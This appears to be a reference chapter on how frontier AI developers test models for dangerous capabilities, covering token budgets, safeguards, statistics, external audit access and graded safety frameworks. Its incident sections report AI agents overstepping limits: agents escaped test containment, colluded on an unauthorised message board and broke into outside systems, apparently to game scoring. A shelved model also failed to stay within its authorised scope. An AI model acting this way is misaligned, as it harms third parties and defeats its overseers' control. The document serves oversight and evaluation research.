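In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five difficult benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, while the usual budgets on these benchmarks start at tens of thousands. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier steps and continued. Models could submit up to 999 answers. The researchers ran each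 task ten times with each model. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they only acknowledged receiving it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 points, though the researchers used only 12 problems. On both tests, the spread around the average gain was nearly as large as the gain itself. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on a software benchmark that testers already run with up to about 16 million tokens when the budget was nearly doubled, and by about as little on a medical benchmark.

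Scores on hacking tasks depend strongly on the budget a model is given. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the longest task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. A spending cap can also lower scores. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0 percent of tasks with a cap of $5 and on 19.2 percent with a cap of $10. More than half of its runs had stopped early because they hit the cap.

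A model that reaches its limit before solving a task would not always succeed with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed "Model E" that reached its token limit on about 81 percent of the hacking tasks it failed. A much larger budget brought almost no additional successes. A checker therefore needs to know the budget, how many failed runs reached it, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. If it was, the reported score is only a lower bound. The developer can settle this by running a sample of the tasks with a larger budget, and a sound report includes the result.

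Token budgets also affect comparisons between models. Both McFadyen and colleagues and UK AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones. This is a serious problem for the first Heron report, which relied on a comparison with the previous model. If the developer gives both models the same small budget, it may cut off the long tasks on which Heron is better and conclude that the two are about equal. Such a comparison needs a range of budgets, up to the largest a serious attacker could afford.

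A score also depends on the tester's skill and the scoring rule. Stein-Perlman compared two scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 and METR got 0.51, although Anthropic cautioned that the two were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The second figure better reflects what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result.

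A sound report lists the prompts, tools, token and time limits, number of attempts and any further training, and explains how these match the attacker's resources. Even the better reports are often vague about that match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75 percent on this criterion because it had tied its elicitation effort to the resources of its assumed attackers, but noted that the developer hadn't specified those resources. A thin report has a sentence such as "we used custom prompting to elicit the model's full capabilities", which doesn't give readers enough detail to judge the test.

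Thorough elicitation costs developers money because they have to run many tasks several times each. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. For hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, $15,000 would pay for about 1,500 runs.

### Safeguards off and on

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A test with these safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what a user can get out of it. A checker needs both results, since refusals can hide what a model knows, as they may have done in the first Heron report.

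*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) showed the difference between what a model knows and what it will help with. It tested four models from 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The researchers had no versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the mild questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45 percent. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15 percent.

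On the dangerous requests alone, o1 and Gemini look about equally safe. But o1 knew much more chemistry, so it would be more useful to anyone who got around its refusals. Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily, so the study does not show that any of the models was safe. It does show that a reader should next ask how a model scores with its safeguards off. If the score is low and the elicitation was good, the case for safety doesn't depend on the safeguards. If the score is high, the developer has to show how hard it tried to break the safeguards, because the case for safety depends entirely on them.

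The report should list the safeguards active in each test, the number of questions the model refused, and the attempts to get past the refusals. In *STREAM*'s example, testers used 47 techniques for tricking the model into answering, along with others for evading filters. Their colleagues had spent 240 hours developing these techniques. A minimal report would state only that the developer tested "the production model", or that the model "reliably refuses" harmful requests.

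Removing safeguards sometimes damages a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards in place than without them. A cautious checker should treat the higher score as the better estimate of what the model can do.

### Comparison with people

Many reports compare a model with human experts, and a reader should check whether that comparison fits the threat. If the worry is that a beginner could make a weapon, the model can be dangerous without matching a virologist, as long as it knows a good deal more than the beginner. A developer that writes "the model remains below expert level" may therefore not have addressed the threat it described.

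The report should say how many people took the test, what their qualifications were, how the developer found them, how long they had and how much they were paid. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, 15 specialists with doctorates had up to eight hours each and earned $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. They averaged 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 52 to 72. Even a well-run comparison can leave a range this wide, so a model that scored 57 percent could be worse than such specialists or just as good, which readers couldn't tell from the human average alone.

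If poorly motivated volunteers rush through the test, their average drops and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Unusually strong experts raise the average and make the model look safer than it is. Developers have an interest in avoiding the first error, but much less interest in noticing that they recruited unusually strong experts.

If there was no human comparison, the developer should explain why and offer another standard for judging the scores. Recruiting people may be illegal or too expensive, or models may already outperform human experts on the test. A panel of independent specialists can agree in advance on which scores would worry them. Comparison with an older model is the cheapest substitute and the riskiest. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it can have a ratchet effect, in which a series of small, acceptable increases hides a large total one.

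### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the developer runs Heron ten times on a long laboratory planning task, and it fails every time. The report concludes that the developer found "no dangerous capability". Ten failures are weak statistical evidence for that conclusion.

Let p be the chance that Heron succeeds on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because a higher rate would make such a run of failures very unlikely. Solving for p gives

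p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that succeeds about 26 percent of the time would still fail all ten runs of a test 5 percent of the time, so ten failures do not rule out a success rate that high. When a larger number of runs all fail, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the equivalent success rate.

A user can also try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with chance p, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^20. When p is 26 percent, that chance is more than 99 percent.

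| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.3% | 5% |

As the last row shows, a developer would need well over a thousand runs without a single success to show that somebody with 20 tries has at most a 5 percent chance of success. Careful evaluators don't come close to this on individual tasks. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition, and UK AISI has used about five runs for its largest token budgets. They learn about a model's general ability by testing it on many tasks, which is a sensible use of money. But a developer that bases a safety claim on one crucial task can't use results from other tasks to make up for having too few runs on that one.

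These figures are the highest rates the test could not rule out, and the true rate may well be zero. They also assume that the runs are independent, and may be too high or too low if they are not.

The formula gives an upper bound only for the setup that the developer tested, so the bound can be misleading if a problem with that setup causes all the runs to fail. If a tool is broken or the token budget is too small, ten runs can all fail for that one reason, and another 290 would add nothing. UK AISI saw something similar when Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the control systems.

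It can also fail because tasks differ. Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the problems in some field and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 25 percent, but a user with one particular problem gains nothing from trying 20 times, so the figure of 99.8 percent is far too high. Readers can tell which situation applies if the report gives results for each task.

A user's later tries may be better than earlier ones, because people learn from failure and adjust their requests. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Hackers get this feedback easily, because a break-in either works or doesn't. In biology, a beginner with 20 different protocols may not know which one is correct, and testing them takes time and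 materials. Repeated tries are therefore probably more dangerous in hacking than in biology, though a model that can check its own work would narrow the gap.

A sound report gives at least the number of runs and an uncertainty range for each main result. For open-ended tasks, it should give the best result as well as the average, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. A thin report gives one percentage for each test, or only the word "below".

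### The version on sale

Developers often continue training a model during testing, so the released model may differ from the version tested. The report should identify each tested version and state whether any is identical to the released model. If none is, the developer should estimate how much the released model's abilities differ from those of a tested version, for example by running both on a test where neither scores near the maximum.

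Versions of the same model can differ greatly in capability. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version got stuck in Cooling Tower, but McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A safety case based on the earlier version would have been out of date even though the product name was the same.

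After release, a model can become more capable without further training if its developer gives it new tools or lets it work for longer at a time. A checker should ask whether the developer tested the model with at least the tools and working time that customers have.

### What outsiders could see and repeat

Outside testing adds confidence only if the testers had enough access to find a problem. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' background, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. A sentence such as "external experts also assessed the model" is therefore weak evidence on its own.

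*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that make such claims easier to compare. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper calls access black-box when testers can only put questions to the model and read its output, white-box when they can examine and change its internal workings, and grey-box when their access falls in between.

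| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Question it, including versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch filters off | Its instructions and safeguards, the main topics in its training data, and brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train it further on their own data, change how it chooses words and see the probabilities behind them | Also the settings it runs with and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
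| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and alter its internal states, and examine the filters directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and the detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, testers who find a dangerous ability have shown that it exists. If they find nothing, they can conclude only that any dangers are not obvious, because they may not have found the right way to ask. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for minor updates or low-risk models.

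AL2 makes a negative result more convincing. Testers can train the model on examples of the task to see whether it has an ability that ordinary prompting missed. They can also read the probability the model assigns to a particular answer to measure rare behaviour without hundreds of runs. This partly solves the sample-size problem for short answers, but it helps much less with tasks that take thousands of steps. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for releases with a significant jump in ability and believe developers could provide it today.

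At AL3, testers can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming and compare the developer's published results with the original transcripts. This could help them judge whether the assessment is honest, as well as what the model can do. No outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a company's closed model when the proposal appeared, so nobody yet knows how much confidence this would add in practice.

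The levels are meant to match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This mapping is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they worked only from public information about the access that companies give. The Code itself treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual access has been much shorter. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is below even AL1 and usually lets testers do little more than run the tests they already have.

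Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and each evaluation takes up staff time. A long test also makes it more likely that the model will change before release. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and controlled connections to the developer's servers can deal with most of the security risk. Even if they are wrong, a developer can disclose how much access it gave without creating any of these problems, so a report that omits this deserves suspicion.

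Outsiders should also be able to repeat at least some of the work. Repeating all of it is often impossible because the test used private questions or a special model version, and publishing the questions could put them in later models' training data. A developer can still keep the tested version available to evaluators after the release, name any public benchmark it used and describe any changes to it. If the developer changes a public benchmark without explaining how, readers can't compare its score with anyone else's.

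### Signs of a minimal-compliance test

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but several together are a good reason to ask the developer for its records.

- The report names a type of risk but no attacker, or the test gives the model fewer resources than the attacker would have.
- No score is identified that would have changed the developer's decision.
- The threshold first appears next to the result, or has moved since the previous report without explanation.
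- The main evidence of safety is that the new model scores about the same as the old one.
- Token limits and numbers of attempts are missing, or most failed runs ended at the limit.
- The developer tested only with safeguards on, or counted refusals as wrong answers.
- The model is "below expert level", but the threat is a beginner.
- "No dangerous capability found" rests on a handful of runs, with no range of uncertainty.
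- The report does not make clear whether the tested version is the released one.
- Outside testers appear without their names, their access or the number of days they had.

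## What developers' published assessments show so far

Most leading developers now publish results from their pre-release tests, a practice the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as common. Outsiders have used this material to grade the developers, and most of the grades are low. Some graded the companies' plans, others graded how much the companies disclose, and only one of the main studies tried to grade the testing.

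### Grades for the plans

The most detailed grading of safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scores twelve companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

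Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The other seven scored between 8 and 18, with Cohere last, and the median across all twelve was 18. The researchers acknowledge that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

These totals are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without waiting for better science. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, a reviewer can't tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

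A commitment scores higher if it is firmly worded, so "we will" earns more points than "we may consider". The scores do not measure whether the commitment is adequate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also do not show whether companies keep their commitments. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model report. A draft of xAI's framework had also included specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests, but the final version omitted them.

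Companies revise these documents often, so any grade soon goes out of date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used the public versions of the twelve frameworks to test whether an outsider could follow the changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and checked, for each change that affected what a company had committed to do, whether the company's changelog or announcement specified which commitment had changed and in which direction. In 64 percent of cases it did not. The figure was 30 percent under a looser standard that accepted a mention of the general kind of commitment. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to identify weakenings (70 percent) more often than strengthenings (52 percent).

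The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu used a system built on Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, then checked 244 entries individually and a sample of the rest. No second person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs by the same model mostly agreed, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stricter in one way and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings.

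Zhu's finding still exposes a weakness in SB 53, which makes developers justify a material modification but not list what changed. Anthropic goes further than the Act requires by publishing a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework from version 2.2 onward. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, but the changelog and version history did not clearly describe two of them. Anthropic has been less open with its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its changelog describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the texts of the earlier three, so outsiders cannot check the description.

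### Grades for disclosure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. One was to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking a model to find its dangers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

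The researchers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies had not promised to publish anything beyond one commitment on public reporting, and Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average score for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it. But the developer in the thin Heron report would probably have earned the marks for internal and external testing, because it ran a test, consulted two biologists and published an account of both.

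*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring thirteen companies on what they reveal about their flagship models and the effects of those models. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). A longer account under the same title, from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored only 14 and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

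A company's transparency score may partly reflect its willingness to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports. The index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and could easily have missed information that a company would have supplied. The index also covered models such as Claude 4 and o3, which newer models have since replaced.

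*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines several of the measures differently, so its scores are hard to compare with the others'. The paper rates each company on five indicators, but it describes its rankings as indicative only and recommends that someone with access beyond the public documents repeat the exercise. It also found that the disclosures for GPT-6 Astra included a notable decline in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, so published assessments do sometimes contain results that are unwelcome to the developer.

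### Grades for the testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading the tests themselves. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition of the index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance scholar Robert Trager, then awarded letter grades. The indicators had no fixed weights, and not every expert graded every field.

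Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind got a C (2.01), Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

One of the six fields, risk assessment, deals directly with dangerous-capability tests. Its indicators cover the tests a company runs, how openly it describes its elicitation, trials with human participants, independent review of its tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it tests for more kinds of risk and works with more outside testers. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed.

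The reviewers credited the three leaders with structured elicitation, including tests on versions of their models without the usual refusal training. But even these developers lacked two of the strongest kinds of evidence. For the flagship models in the index, no company had run a controlled trial with human participants like the one with 200 beginners in the second Heron report. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

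The institute couldn't verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company that tests badly from one that discloses little. Some indicators also measure something other than safety practice, such as whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire or endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. These indicators fall under information sharing, so they affect the overall grade but not the grade for risk assessment.

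| Study | Who graded | Companies | Criteria | Result | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | SaferAI researchers | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | 8% to 34%, median 18% | The framework contains specific, firm commitments |
| Wang and colleagues | University researchers | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% to 83.3%, average 53% | The company published evidence that it kept its 2023 commitments |
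| Wan and colleagues | University researchers | 13 | Disclosure about flagship models and their effects | Average 40 out of 100 | The company discloses a lot |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts | 9 | 37 indicators in six fields | F to C+ | Experts think well of the company's safety practices, as far as they can see them |

Nobody appears to have graded the first filings under SB 53 as a set. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the American state laws only as background. Singer and colleagues advise California on how to implement SB 53. The closest thing to a public review of a company's compliance is still the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned one safeguard for one model.

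### How much outsiders get to see

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but they have had little time, only about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluators have also worked through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. Some have received versions with the refusals removed, or models the developer uses only internally. But access to a model doesn't reveal how a company monitors and contains the copies its own staff use.

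Outside testing may also come too late to protect against internal use. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside evaluations relate to internal use, and it said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The other companies may well do the same, so OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning that the evaluator had employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic therefore couldn't have disclosed in a model report.

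The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, but nobody has settled what such an evaluator should do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that no standard exists for a rigorous embedded audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none if auditors can't talk to the staff. If he is right, a law that grants auditors only documents would leave them much worse off than METR was at Anthropic.

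### A release that OpenAI called off

A developer's own tests can change its decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

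These tests meet at least half of the definition of a substantive test, because they could produce results unfavorable to the developer and did. They also seem to bear on a real risk, since a model that exceeds its authority is more likely to evade human control. They measured how the model behaved when given limits, rather than a more usual capability threshold such as help with a biological weapon. A developer that tested only for dangerous knowledge could have missed the problem.

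It is harder to tell how much the test results influenced the decision to shelve the model. OpenAI was already under pressure. The Next Web reported that by August it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The same results might not have stopped a release six months earlier. Shelving the model also meant that OpenAI did not have to publish a model report under SB 53, so outsiders can't check how many tests it ran, what result it would have accepted, or whether it applied a rule set in advance.

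The Future of Life Institute presents Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a model too consequential to release without strong restrictions, because it could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks by itself. In June Anthropic publicly released a version with safeguards, called Fable 5. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic and the department evidently disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough.

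### An intrusion that the reports did not anticipate

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

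METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

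OpenAI's earlier model reports gave readers little reason to expect this. In February, its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex concluded, on admittedly indirect evidence, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. METR's findings don't prove that conclusion wrong, because the July incident involved different models. But the system card assessed what one model could do by itself, and a low score for a single agent doesn't limit what a large group can do. METR described hundreds of agents sharing information and working towards the same end.

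The intrusion also began inside a test. Model reports describe what happened in an evaluation, usually on the assumption that the evaluation environment was secure. The reporting criteria in *STREAM* cover threats, elicitation and scoring but have no group for containment, so a checker who followed them closely would not have asked whether the models could get out. The institute's July grades show the same gap, because OpenAI led on risk assessment in the month of the intrusion. However, the graders had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before allowing it broadly.

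METR's account also has limits. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The account is probably right that agents cooperated on a large scale, but its exact counts are less certain. Even so, in six days inside the company the investigators produced a much fuller account of the agents' behaviour than the published reports had offered.

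Anthropic had a failure similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as far back as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the institute's index. The two companies may still test more carefully than the others, as their grades suggest, since a company that runs few hacking tests has fewer chances to discover a failure like this.

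### Tests that stay private

Published model reports are a biased sample because they mostly cover models that developers decided to release. If a test leads a company to shelve a model, retrain it or keep it for internal use, the result may never become public. Developers can therefore look less careful than they are, since their decisions not to release a model stay hidden. Their models can also look safer than they are, because the most worrying results may concern models that outsiders never see. California's summaries on internal use go to a state office, not to the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, which would let outsiders learn about some of this work without waiting for a leak or an accident.

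Developers' published assessments can't show what companies would have done without a law. Developers were already publishing frameworks and model reports before SB 53 took effect, and the studies from 2025 cover that largely voluntary period. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws affected the documents. But it also found that the first four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Competition, public incidents and more capable models also put pressure on companies over the same months, so comparing their reports from before and after SB 53 can't isolate the law's effect.

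Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either. Mistral received the lowest grade in the index even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest rules on testing. But the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission could begin to impose fines. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no frameworks, but they answer to Chinese regulators who expect different things of them, so their conduct doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done if California had never acted.

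## Why a developer may stop at the minimum

A developer can stop at the legal minimum without meaning to deceive anyone, because going further costs money and may produce evidence that others could use against it. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. They call the result proxy compliance, in which an AI vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

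### The vendor's choice

The model has a vendor that sells an AI system, a buyer that builds the system into its work, and a regulator that follows fixed rules. The vendor first chooses its openness to audit, t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its mitigation, e, the effort it makes to reduce harm. Openness includes how complete the vendor's documentation is and what it lets outside testers do and publish. The buyer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and then chooses m, how closely to monitor the system. If harm follows, the regulator can penalise the vendor only when there is evidence.

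Without mitigation, the chance of harm is θ. With it, the chance of harm, q, is

q = θ − e

and cannot fall below zero. The chance that the vendor's openness and the buyer's monitoring bring evidence to light is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much each of them contributes. Regulators and testers who have their own access add a further amount, Δ, which the vendor cannot control. If the buyer buys, the vendor's payoff is

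B − k_t t²/2 − k_e e²/2 − λF × q × (p + Δ)

B is the value of the sale, k_t and k_e set the costs of openness and mitigation, and λF is the size of the penalty. Both costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of openness or mitigation costs more than the one before.

The buyer buys only if t reaches a floor, t̄, such as a certification requirement. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent is the published framework and model report that the law requires. Above the floor, B stays the same because the buyer pays nothing for extra openness, but that openness still costs the vendor money and makes evidence more likely. The buyer monitors a more open vendor a little less, but Burnat and Davidson prove that this never fully offsets the higher chance of evidence. Any openness above t̄ therefore leaves the vendor worse off, so it stops there.

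Mitigation does bring the vendor something, because it reduces the chance of a penalty. The vendor adds mitigation until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

e = (λF / k_e) × (H + Δ), where H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm) / (1 + βm)

H is slightly larger than p because a safer system also gives the buyer less reason to monitor, which the vendor counts as a gain. If evidence rarely comes to light, H + Δ is small and the vendor makes little effort.

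The buyer monitors until the cost of looking harder equals the extra loss it expects to recover:

k_m m = κ × q × δ/(1 + s) × β × exp(−αt̄ − βm)

Here k_m sets the cost of monitoring, κ is the buyer's loss if harm occurs, and δ is the share of that loss it could recover with evidence. The switching cost, s, reduces that share. A buyer that has built its business around one system can't credibly threaten to leave, so it gains less from evidence and looks for less of it.

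### A worked example

Burnat and Davidson set θ at 0.6, the floor at 0.2, and every other quantity except s and Δ at 1. With these values, society would want mitigation of 0.6, which removes the harm entirely. They solve the equations for three settings, shown in the first three rows of the table. The last row is this reference's own calculation from the same equations.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring, m | Mitigation, e | Expected harm |
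|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High switching costs, modest independent audit (own arithmetic) | 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The vendor's openness is 0.2 in every row, so an inspector who checked only the visible requirement would find four identical vendors, even though expected harm ranges from 0.37 to zero.

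In the first row, evidence comes to light only about a fifth of the time. An audit exposure of 0.2 roughly doubles the vendor's risk and cuts expected harm by nearly half, while easier switching cuts it by about a quarter. The model doesn't include the cost of either reform, so these figures don't show that audits are better value. Audit exposure in the third row is higher than necessary. By Burnat and Davidson's formula, a Δ of about 0.42 would remove all the harm in this example whatever the switching cost, so easier switching contributes nothing to the third row's reduction of harm to zero.

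### How far the model applies to frontier AI

Burnat and Davidson call the numbers illustrative and don't claim to estimate any policy's effect. The model covers one vendor at one moment, with no rivals and no reputation to protect. Its results depend heavily on the penalty. If λF were 0.1 instead of 1, easier switching and strong audit together would leave expected harm at about 0.46, by this reference's arithmetic. A weak penalty is a realistic worry, because California's maximum penalty per violation is tiny compared with a large frontier developer's revenue.

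The worst mismatch is over who gets hurt. In the model, the buyer monitors only because it loses when harm occurs. But a bank that uses Heron to write software would lose no more than anyone else if a stranger used Heron to make a pathogen. If κ is set to zero, the buyer stops monitoring, and without independent audit expected harm is about 0.42 at any switching cost, which is worse than the first row. For catastrophic risks, then, the discipline that customers provide in the model mostly disappears. Burnat and Davidson make a similar point, noting that proxy compliance can persist at moderate switching costs if the buyer has little at stake.

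They also assume that everyone knows θ, so their vendor never has to decide whether to find out how dangerous its product is. That decision is the most important one for a frontier developer.

### Reluctance to find bad news

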